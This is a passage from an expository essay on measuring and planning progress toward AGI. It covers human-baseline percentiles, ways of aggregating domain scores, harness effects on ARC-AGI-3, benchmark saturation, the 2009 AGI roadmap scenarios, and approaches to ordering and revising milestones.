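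Its main weakness for this purpose is that it assumes a question is equally difficult for everyone of the same ability. That is often untrue across people and machines; GPT-4, for example, has trouble recognising letters. Testers who estimate difficulty from people alone should check whether the machine's mistakes follow the same pattern.

### Stating the uncertainty

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty. First, the tasks may be poor or too similar. Second, they may fail to isolate the faculty, or the system may have seen them before. Third, a generative model's results can vary widely across attempts at the same task, particularly if the task has many steps.

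A small human sample also makes the percentile less certain. If the office assistant outscores 62 people out of 100, its true percentile could easily be anywhere from about 52 to 72. With 620 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 59 to 65.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index and gives a range with each score. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9), and Claude Fable 5, from June, scores 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8). The ranges overlap almost completely, so the 0.8-point difference alone is little reason to think Claude Fable 5 is the better model. Without the ranges, a reader would probably take that difference as progress.

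### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues score systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains, rather than comparing them with a distribution of human performance. A system earns points by passing the tasks in each domain, and a score of 100 means AGI. The researchers weight the domains equally to favour breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Because they specify the tasks in words, anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two graders may reach different totals.

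| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

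GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and did not improve in three domains. In memory retrieval, neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

The weights inside each domain also affect the score. In hearing, speech recognition and voice carry seven of the ten points. GPT-5 earned six points by getting full marks for speech recognition and two-thirds of the marks for its voice. It got nothing for distinguishing speech sounds, for rhythm or for musical judgement. When *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* weights all five parts equally, the score falls from 60 percent to about 33.

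Hendrycks and colleagues say a total of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain. GPT-5's 57 percent doesn't mean that it outperforms 57 percent of people or can do 57 percent of their work. An ordinary graduate would score below 100, since many people with degrees have forgotten their calculus, but it is hard to know what a typical graduate would get without results from a human sample.

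The figures are also old. In August 2026 the framework's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the scores from the original table. The 57 percent score is for a model from August 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the state of AI in late 2026.

### How the method of averaging decides the verdict

Suppose system A is at the 90th percentile on eight faculties and the 5th on the other two, while system B is at the 60th on all ten. Which is closer to general intelligence depends on how one combines the ten numbers:

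| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 20 | 60 |
| Minimum | 5 | 60 |

A comfortably wins on the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which makes low scores count for more. A loses on the geometric mean and on every stricter rule.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats these rules as members of one family:

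$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s$ terms are the scores, and $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as $p$ approaches −∞. The paper proposes averaging the result over every $p$ from −1 to 1, so that nobody has to pick one value. On that measure, A scores about 49 and B scores 60.

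The paper applies this to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, starting from a total of 58 for GPT-5 where they now give 57:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Averaged over $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how the paper handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. To avoid this, the paper replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1 percent, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39. The 24 also depends on this choice, though less so, and the safer conclusion to draw from the paper is that GPT-5's profile was very uneven.

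The paper supports its measure by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence because the two scales have nothing in common except that both run to 100, and a harder set of puzzles would have given a different match.

Averaging percentiles has a further problem because percentiles are ranks. If A's two weak faculties fell from the 5th percentile to the 1st, its geometric mean would drop from 50 to about 37, even though A was already nearly useless at both.

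A should not rank above B when we judge whether a system is general. If A's two weak faculties are learning and planning, 95% of people would do better at both, and A couldn't be trusted with most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total score can hide this kind of failure, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, and Hiscott set the threshold for AGI at a total score above 95. This excludes any system that scores zero in a domain, but a system that scores 9.9 in nine domains and only 6.5 in the tenth would still pass.

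The planner has to say beforehand which faculties are essential, set a pass mark for each of those, and let strengths make up for weaknesses only among the rest. Setting a pass mark for every faculty would judge the system by its lowest score, and a blind person would fail that test on vision despite clearly having general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

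Averages are still useful for following progress. Under the minimum rule, GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 because each had a zero on at least one capability, so a team tracking only the minimum would have missed every improvement between them.

### The harness and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. These percentages reflect how efficiently a system plays as well as how many levels it completes. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the score is based on the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. Using fewer actions than a person earns no extra credit. A score of 63 percent could come from completing every level with about 26 percent more actions than people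 use, or from completing fewer levels more efficiently.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company. Between moves, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
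|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, with the best score costing $18,817 compared with $26,098 in the standard harness. In the standard harness, low effort did worse than none, which may be noise or may be related to how the model keeps notes. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single run.

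In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, but the model itself had not changed.

OpenAI gave the 99.9 percent figure in its launch announcement and described the test as saturated. Many news reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, is still very large.

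Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers can't use the adapter, which is a good reason not to rank companies by it. But the standard harness may not give the more accurate comparison with people. It makes the model recover its train of thought from notes between moves, which people don't have to do, so the adapter is closer to human conditions in that respect. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now intends to publish both results with clear labels, which seems right.

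### Faulty tasks and tests that run out

A test can also grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and automated checks decide whether a model has repaired each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and The Decoder both report that OpenAI found flawed checks that reject correct repairs in at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems. A programmer who repaired every bug properly could therefore lose about 16 points out of 100.

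OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models failed them, so the other 362 probably have a lower rate of faults. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This exposure raises scores while faulty checks lower them, which makes the scores hard to correct afterwards. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Item response theory might have helped detect the faulty checks earlier, since a check that rejects good repairs will fail strong and weak programmers alike.

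Other tests become uninformative because systems become too capable for them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

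To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, testers need tasks of about that length. If the model completes nearly all the tasks they have, they know that its horizon is longer than those tasks but not by how much. Without tasks of around 40 hours, they could not check whether a model had reached a 40-hour milestone.

Creating longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to attempt them too. Having three people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work. A team that expects its system to improve quickly should start on the harder test well before the current one can no longer measure improvement. The same applies to ARC-AGI-3, where a score of 99.9 percent leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

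### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally, and it may not be possible to separate the parts cleanly. Testing the model alone would also provide little information about the system customers will use.

A system that looks up history on the internet shows only that it can search, not what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would decide separately for each test whether to allow tools, and would require at least that the people in the baseline get the same ones. ARC Prize faced this issue when it tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. Astra built a small library of tools for some games. The human participants had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

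The best harness depends on what the team wants to decide. To see whether a new model is better than the last one, the team should keep the harness fixed. To see whether the product meets the target, it should test the product as customers will get it. To check whether a system has become dangerous, it should use the strongest harness it can build, because someone else may build an equally strong one later.

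All the scores in a profile must come from one system, or the profile will describe a system that doesn't exist. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives a case where this could go wrong. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine the capabilities of two systems in one profile.

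### Median adult, expert or 99th percentile

A percentile is hard to interpret without knowing who was in the sample. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with adults in general, while Morris and colleagues compare them with people who have the relevant skill. Suppose 1% of adults program for a living, and they all program better than everyone else. A system at the 99th percentile of adults would then be about as good as the weakest professional, and the median professional would be at the 99.5th percentile.

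According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. They consider a system above the median on all ten faculties likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that.

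Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is considerably harder than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would do it. If every pair correlated at 0.5, which is more realistic, and scores followed a bell curve, one adult in eleven would. A team that adopts this threshold is therefore requiring something most people can't do, which may be sensible for a machine meant to work across many jobs.

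The 99th percentile is harder to reach than the median, and also harder to measure. If a system outscores 99 people in a sample of 100, its true percentile could be anywhere from about the 95th upward, so the sample needs to include thousands of people. The test also needs enough very hard questions to distinguish among the best people. For most plans, the median is the better requirement for breadth, with an expert standard added for the few capabilities that the system's purpose depends on. A company building an AI lawyer would want it to reach the median on social cognition and score well above the median on legal reasoning.

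Requiring a system to pass on many faculties also raises the chance that it fails because of measurement error. Suppose a system is truly at the 60th percentile on all ten, and each measurement has a typical error of 5 points. It will score below the median on at least one faculty about one time in five, and so wrongly fail the test. The team should decide in advance how to handle a near miss, for example by allowing one retest of that faculty with fresh tasks. If retests are unlimited, a system that is slightly too weak will eventually pass by luck.

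## Writing milestones and choosing their order

A test and a pass mark for each capability let a team tell when that capability is finished. To tell whether the whole project is progressing, the team also needs milestones, which usually require several capabilities at once, and some idea of which milestones to attempt first.

### The landscape drawn in Knoxville

Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised the AGI Roadmap Workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. According to the Foresight Institute's account, they wanted to find milestones and metrics for judging progress. Adams and colleagues published the results in 2012.

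The participants had no agreed starting point, so they decided to draw the terrain first and then place milestones on it. They took the idea from drivers' maps, which show the terrain so that drivers can choose their own route, rather than the single line from start to finish that a technology roadmap usually shows.

The vertical axis of their map is what an individual can do, divided into the four stages of child development proposed by the psychologist Jean Piaget:

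- *Sensorimotor* (birth to 2 years): reaching, grasping, walking, looking for a hidden object.
- *Preoperational* (2 to 6): language, drawing and mental images, which the child can't yet combine logically.
- *Concrete operational* (6 to adolescence): reasoning about classes and numbers.
- *Formal operational* (adolescence onward): deduction and reasoning about hypothetical events.

The horizontal axis represents engagement with other people and their culture, and uses three concepts from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *Internalization* turns talking aloud into silent thought. The *zone of proximal development* covers what a child can do with help but not yet alone. *Tools of intellectual adaptation* are the books, calculators and traditions that a culture hands down. Adams and colleagues put full human-level intelligence at the far end of both axes, along with Nilsson's employment test.

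The vertical axis is a sequence with ages attached, but the horizontal axis is much less strictly defined. A four-year-old might talk herself through a jigsaw while her father helps and a picture book lies open beside her. This involves all three of Vygotsky's concepts at once, so it is hard to say exactly what a milestone's horizontal position means.

### The scenarios

Each milestone on the map is a scenario that combines tasks with the environment where a system does them. Adams and colleagues paired the two because a change of environment can change the task. For example, much of the software for a car that crosses a desert would also be useful in a city, but the car's builders would have to rethink what it must do.

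| Scenario | Set-up | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | The system sees the screen, hears the sound and works the controller. Some games are new to its developers. | Learning by experiment, vision, long-term strategy |
| Preschool | A robot or virtual character plays with blocks, balls and toys, talks, and acts out roles. | Combining perception, movement, language and social skill |
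| Reading comprehension | The system works through the primary school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests. | Language, linking text to pictures, judging a text |
| Story and scene comprehension | The system turns a story into a film sequence, or describes a film in words. | Links between perception, mental representation and language |
| School | A virtual student joins a real high school class, displayed on a big screen. | Academic learning, understanding classmates |
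| Wozniak test | A robot makes coffee in a stranger's home. | Coordinating many skills without a set procedure |

Adams and colleagues refer to seven scenarios but describe them under six headings. There are seven if the robot and virtual preschools are counted separately.

Each scenario breaks down into tasks. In the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. In the robot preschool, the tester asks the robot about moments when it received an unusually large or small reward, which it should remember better than random moments. In the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the robot must realise when it has knocked on the wrong door.

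The reading scenario is harder than it sounds. In an early picture book, much of the story may be in the pictures, so the system has to match the characters in the text to the drawings and infer what each one is doing from a single pose. Later it has to read as a critic, working out what the author wanted and judging whether the book is fair.

Some scenarios let a team skip abilities it hasn't built yet. In the school scenario, hidden staff may do the speech and gesture recognition so that researchers can study academic learning before their vision system works. These staff do the job of Yamakawa's stubs. They let different groups work at the same time, although passing with their help is a smaller achievement than passing without it.

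Adams and colleagues list what the scenarios leave out, including artistic work, negotiation, leadership, and complicated jobs such as rescues. They invite other researchers to fill these gaps.

### Why the workshop set no order

The developmental theories suggest an order, but Adams and colleagues chose not to impose one on their list of competencies. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come first, while those who built logic-based systems found it more natural to begin with language and inference. Any official order would have favoured one camp, and the workshop was meant to help the camps work together. For the same reason, Adams and colleagues doubted that a single competition could cover the whole roadmap, since its organisers would have to choose which tasks came first.

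This was fair to the researchers, but it meant the roadmap gave little advice on what to do next. The map implies a rough order, because a scenario higher up requires a later stage of development. However, the later stage may be easier for a machine, as GPT-4's trouble with letters showed. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that the organisers were disappointed. They had hoped for a single route but got many, with no way to tell at the outset which was easiest.

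### Why partial progress is hard to measure

Adams and colleagues offered a rough scale, which they said was not a rigorous measure. If a system did well on tasks covering 25 percent of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its builders could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 percent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they would have almost reached AGI.

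Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, note that AGI researchers broadly accept several tests of the finished product, such as a robot earning a university degree, but disagree about tests of partial progress. Whenever someone proposes a test for a system that is halfway to AGI, some researchers think it captures the core of the problem and others think a narrow program could pass it. Goertzel (2014) drew the same contrast in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field.

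Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation has three parts:

1. A property of a system is *tricky* if it depends sensitively on details of how the system is built, so that a small change in the design can make the property disappear.
2. *Cognitive synergy* means that general intelligence depends on components helping one another. Suppose it takes ten. With eight, the system is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything.
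3. *Tricky cognitive synergy* adds that, for any given task, some much simpler program does better than six of the ten components working without the other four.

If all this is true, a special-purpose program will pass any intermediate test more easily than an unfinished AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore found the third claim plausible because of their work on OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI design. A component that has to work with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, and such components took them longer to build.

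By this argument, the percentage scale can understate or overstate progress. A team that had built six of the ten components might pass almost none of the tasks and report close to 0 percent, even though it was more than halfway. Another team could pass half the tasks with a collection of narrow programs without having built any of the components.

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They admit they have proved nothing, and they deny wanting to avoid tests. Even so, their argument is uncomfortably convenient for anyone with no results to show. If they are right, a project that is nearly finished can have the same poor results as one that will never work, so a funder who accepts the argument can't tell the two apart.

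Some of the difficulty comes from testing only the whole. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, each works with the same reliability, they fail independently, and one failure ruins the job:

| Reliability of each ability | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A team that tested only the job would see almost no progress while the system's abilities improved from 50 to 80 percent reliability, but testing the abilities separately would show steady progress. This is a good reason to set both kinds of milestone, although narrow programs could still pass the separate tests.

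### What recent models suggest

The stronger version of the argument doesn't fit large language models well. GPT-5 did well in mathematics without any lasting memory, so a system that lacks an important component can still do a great deal. The Hendrycks scores and METR's time horizons have also risen fairly steadily from model to model.

The claim about simpler programs also hasn't held up well, though it was reasonable in 2011. For writing, translation and answering questions about a story, developers have generally done better with one large model than with a simple program for each task. A dedicated program may well be better at chess.

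The weaker version is still unresolved. Goertzel and Wigmore were writing about human-level AGI, and nobody can check how the components of such a system interact until someone builds it. Language models may already have most of what they need, or their current path of development may not lead to human-level AGI. A total score also averages many tasks with different requirements, which can make progress look smoother than it is on any single job. If a model can't hold a job for a year because it lacks lasting memory, adding that memory could sharply improve its performance on whole jobs while raising the total score by only a few points.

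A planner can reasonably expect intermediate results, since at least one approach has produced them. But a rising score doesn't measure how much more progress is needed to reach AGI.

### What makes a good milestone

A good milestone is clear enough that two testers who disagree about AI would agree on whether a system has met it. Adams and colleagues warn that if a team doesn't specify the system, the tasks and the environment, it may give a convincing demonstration that others can't repeat or compare with their own work.

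The milestone should also test what the team really wants to know. Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor substitute for thinking in general, though it had once seemed a good one. In the discussion below their post, Goertzel points out that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, while the programs that solved such analogies had none of them. An exam designed for people relies on these links between human abilities. A team that wants to know whether a system can practise law should give it legal work as well as the bar exam.

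A graded result is more useful than a pass or a fail because the team learns something before the system succeeds. The video-game scenario works well for this because testers can begin with something simpler than Pong and work up to Half-Life, recording both the score and the time the system took to learn. The team still needs to decide which result counts as reaching the milestone.

Finally, the milestone should be hard to satisfy by a trick. "A computer writes a published book" could have been claimed in 1984, when a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, credited to a program called Racter. Readers were interested in the strange prose mainly because a computer had produced it. Adams and colleagues worry about a "big switch statement", a program that recognises which test it is taking and passes it to a program specialised for that test. They recommend a few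 dozen related tasks that can be set in any preschool or with any textbook, so that developers can't prepare for a particular one.

Passing a milestone test is stronger evidence of progress when a dead end would be less likely to pass. Suppose a team thinks its design is equally likely to be a real step toward AGI or a dead end, and a real step would pass the test 80 percent of the time. If a dead end would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the design is a real step from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If a dead end would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance to 89 percent.

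Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher commenting on the post, suggested another defence. He would accept a pass on the coffee test only from a system with a record of gradually learning that skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. An outside tester could make this harder by choosing the skill and watching the system learn it.

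These properties can conflict. The rules of a chess match are clear because the task is narrow, and Adams and colleagues accept that their scenarios are much less precise. The usual remedy is to keep the task broad and put more effort into scoring it.

### Rewriting "understands stories"

"The system understands stories" is a bad milestone, although it names something a team might well want. It is also one of Goertzel and Wigmore's examples of a disputed test. A team could improve the wording as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

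**The milestone should replace "understands" with something observable.** The system could answer questions about what happened, why a character acted, and what each character believes. It could also retell the story as a film sequence, as in the 2009 scenario, but judges would have to mark that by hand, so it works better as a separate milestone. The draft is now "The system answers questions about stories."

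A system may have read thousands of discussions of a famous novel, so the team pays writers for 300 new stories and keeps them private. The draft milestone becomes "The system answers questions about unpublished stories."

Many stories follow familiar patterns, so a system could guess the answer from the pattern. To prevent this, the writers produce two versions of each story that differ in one fact. In one version, Sam leaves before Ben moves the ball, and in the other, Sam stays and watches. A system that always answers "where Sam last put it" or "the red box" gets one version right and the other wrong. It would score 50 percent if each question were graded separately, but zero if it earned credit only for getting both versions right.

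**The human baseline comes from 200 adults** who read some of the same stories and answer the same questions. Each adult reads the two versions of a story several days apart, and the system gets them in separate sessions. Each adult reads only a few pairs, since a 20,000-word story takes about 80 minutes at 250 words a minute.

The team grades the result by testing the system on 100 pairs at each of three lengths (1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words). A system that follows short stories but loses track of long ones gets partial credit, and the team learns at which length it starts to fail.

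**The milestone should fix the test conditions.** An outside tester runs the test once, without internet access. The team must enter the same version of the system it uses for its other milestones. Otherwise, it could build a program that only keeps track of characters.

The finished milestone reads: "On 100 pairs of unpublished stories at each of three lengths, the system answers both versions correctly at least as often as adults do. An outside tester runs the test once, without internet access, on the system used for the other milestones, and publishes all three scores."

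This is a much narrower claim than "understands stories". A system could pass without noticing that a story is funny or badly written. The team should accept this limit and write another milestone if it cares about humour.

### A fixed sequence

The simplest way to order milestones is to number them. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve numbered steps for the following five to ten years. Its goal is an agent that learns throughout its life from its observations, actions and rewards, without special training periods or human-labelled data.

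| Steps | What the researchers work on |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learning continually, first from features people have chosen and then from features the system finds |
| 3–6 | Predicting and controlling an unbroken stream of experience |
| 7 and 9 | Planning, and choosing which possibilities to think about |
| 8, 10 and 11 | Three prototypes of a complete agent |
| 12 | An agent that makes a person or another agent more capable |

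The order follows a principle of meeting each hard problem early, in the simplest setting where it occurs. Step 1 takes one of the simplest kinds of learning system, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. After each prediction it corrects every weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, rescaled to a standard range, and $w_i$ is its weight. The system predicted $y$, and the right answer was $y^*$. The *step size* $\alpha_i$ (alpha) controls how far the weight moves. If the right answer was 10, the prediction was 8 and two inputs both equal 1, a step size of 0.1 moves the first weight by 0.2, while a step size of 0.001 moves the second by 0.002. Ordinarily, an expert sets one step size for the whole system. Sutton and colleagues want the system to learn a separate one for each weight, so that it quickly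 adjusts the weights of relevant inputs and barely changes the others.

Later steps reuse this work in harder settings. At Step 10, the agent starts to set its own subtasks. It picks a feature of its experience that has proved useful, learns behavior that produces it, learns to predict that behavior's results, and plans with those predictions. A household robot might learn to open a cupboard and then treat "open the cupboard" as one action when it plans how to make breakfast. Step 11, called Oak, adds a way to replace subtasks that never help.

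Sutton and colleagues don't expect anyone to follow the numbered steps strictly in order, and some of their group were already working on the complete agents of the last steps. They say researchers can't build a complete system before the component algorithms exist, but also can't know which components it needs until they assemble one. They propose working on both at once and accepting some wasted effort. They also expect the first prototype, at Step 8, to be weak and perhaps unimpressive, which fits Goertzel and Wigmore's view of unfinished systems.

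The plan's main weakness is that most of its steps are research topics with no criteria for completion. Step 2, for example, is to work out how a system should create new features and discard old ones, with no standard for how good the answer has to be. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls Step 2 almost the most important because it makes the rest possible, and hopes to get continual learning in deep networks working well in the next couple of years. So Step 2 was still unfinished about four years into the plan. The steps have no dates, so an outsider can't tell whether that is late.

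The people carrying out the plan have reorganised too. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that Sutton intended to set up a non-profit, OpenMind Research, to implement the plan. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. A numbered sequence probably suits a group like this one, whose members share a theory of which steps depend on which, but it would have been useless in Knoxville, where the participants had no shared theory.

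### A ladder of levels

A ladder ranks the systems a developer expects to build by how much they can do, without explaining how to get from one to the next. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale with five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse |
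| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

According to news reports, a Level 2 system can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The news site PYMNTS reported that a Level 3 system can spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI placed itself at Level 1, close to Level 2.

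Goldman (2024) objected in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI doesn't appear on the scale, even though building it is the company's mission. AGI could be Level 5, Level 4 or some later level that OpenAI hadn't announced. She suspected that the vagueness was useful because OpenAI could claim to be near Level 2 and show that it was keeping up without alarming anyone.

The levels also measure different things. Morris and colleagues keep the range of tasks roughly constant and raise the standard of performance, so a system at a higher level has passed the lower ones. OpenAI changes the kind of task from one level to the next. A system might reach Level 4 by helping to invent a drug but still be too unreliable to book a week of travel unsupervised, and it isn't obvious whether that system is at Level 2, Level 4 or both. GoodAI's five stages partly avoid this problem because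 each describes the state of one developing system.

A ladder is easy to explain to employees and investors, and it can help a regulator prepare for the kind of product that may come next. An engineer needs more detail, because "help with invention" doesn't specify what to build after agents work or how much help is enough.

### Several applications in parallel

In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed developing six applications at the same time: controlling characters in video games, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, proving theorems, and learning to write programs. All six had to run on a single AGI architecture, which they considered critical because a team with only one application would be tempted to specialise its design. They thought the whole roadmap might take a decade or less, though they acknowledged how hard such estimates are.

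The plan is a sensible response to tricky cognitive synergy, whether or not Goertzel and Yu intended it that way. A simple program might beat an unfinished AGI at conversation or at genomics, but it can't easily do both and also control a robot. The rule about using one architecture has to be strict, though. If each application team adds its own modules until the shared part does almost nothing, the project has become six narrow programs. An outside tester could check for this by removing the shared part and measuring how much worse each application performs.

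Working on six applications at once takes a lot of resources, and the applications may need conflicting designs. A change that speeds up the robot's reactions might make the theorem prover worse. To catch such conflicts, the team would have to repeat all six sets of tests after every major change.

### A network of many paths

Gruetzemacher and Paradice would draw their network of possible paths by adapting a method called *scenario network mapping*, in which a group of experts builds the diagram together. Here "scenario" means a possible course of events, not a test as in the 2009 workshop. They recommend 15 to 20 experts, who meet for four sessions over as little as two days:

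1. *Present* (about three hours). The group identifies the technologies behind current AI and votes on the most important recent advances. For each one, people write what led to it on the left of a sheet and what may follow on the right.
2. *Future* (about five hours). The experts describe different ways AGI might arrive, then split up. One half works forward from today's technology and asks what it could lead to. The other half works backward from each vision of AGI and asks what would have to come just before it.
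3. *Connection* (about five hours). The facilitator links the sheets on the wall with ribbon. The group looks for gaps between the forward and backward halves, and small teams try to fill them.
4. *Milestones* (about three hours). The group settles the most important links and adds a layer of milestones to the layer of technologies.

Working both forward and backward can reveal steps that either direction would miss alone. For the household robot, people working forward from today's vision systems might reach a robot that recognises everything in a kitchen. People working backward from a robot that learns a chore from one demonstration would find that it needs to work out which of the householder's movements matter. If none of the forward milestones lead to that ability, the team has found a problem that nobody is working on.

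The network can also show when two routes share a risk. Suppose each of two routes has a 40 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. But suppose both need a new kind of memory that has a 50 percent chance of working, and each route has an independent 80 percent chance if it does. Each route still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 48 percent. A funder who looked at the routes separately would overestimate how much the second one reduces the risk of failure.

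By the time of their 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice had tried the method only in a development workshop with early-career researchers, and the paper contains a generic diagram instead of a finished map of the paths to AGI. Most of the participants found the workshop valuable, but that isn't evidence that the paths were right. The group also removes unpopular items by vote, and a workshop in 2009 could easily have voted out training a large network to predict text. It would be safer to keep the rejected paths on a separate sheet and review them when the map changes.

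The four approaches work at different scales, so a project can combine them. A funder with several teams has to compare routes, so it would do best with a network. A team that has chosen one route can number its steps and should try its system on several unrelated applications as it goes. A ladder is useful mainly for telling other people roughly where the project is.

### Revising the plan without moving the target

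The team learns something new from every milestone, so a plan that never changes is probably a bad one. Sutton and colleagues call all research plans "suspect and provisional". They expect their general vision to stay fairly stable and the path to change much more, and they accept that they may arrive at a somewhat different destination. That is reasonable for basic research, but a project that has promised AGI needs a stricter rule. Otherwise it could call whatever it has built AGI and claim success.

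The team can avoid this by setting different rules for changing the route, the milestones and the target. It may change the route at any time. It may change a future milestone if it publishes the old wording, the new wording and the reason, but it may not rewrite a milestone after seeing the result. If it changes the target, it should announce a new plan and report the system's progress toward both the old and new targets.

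Suppose the system takes the stories test and gets these results:

| Story length | Adults | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 85% | 88% |
| 5,000 words | 83% | 74% |
| 20,000 words | 80% | 41% |

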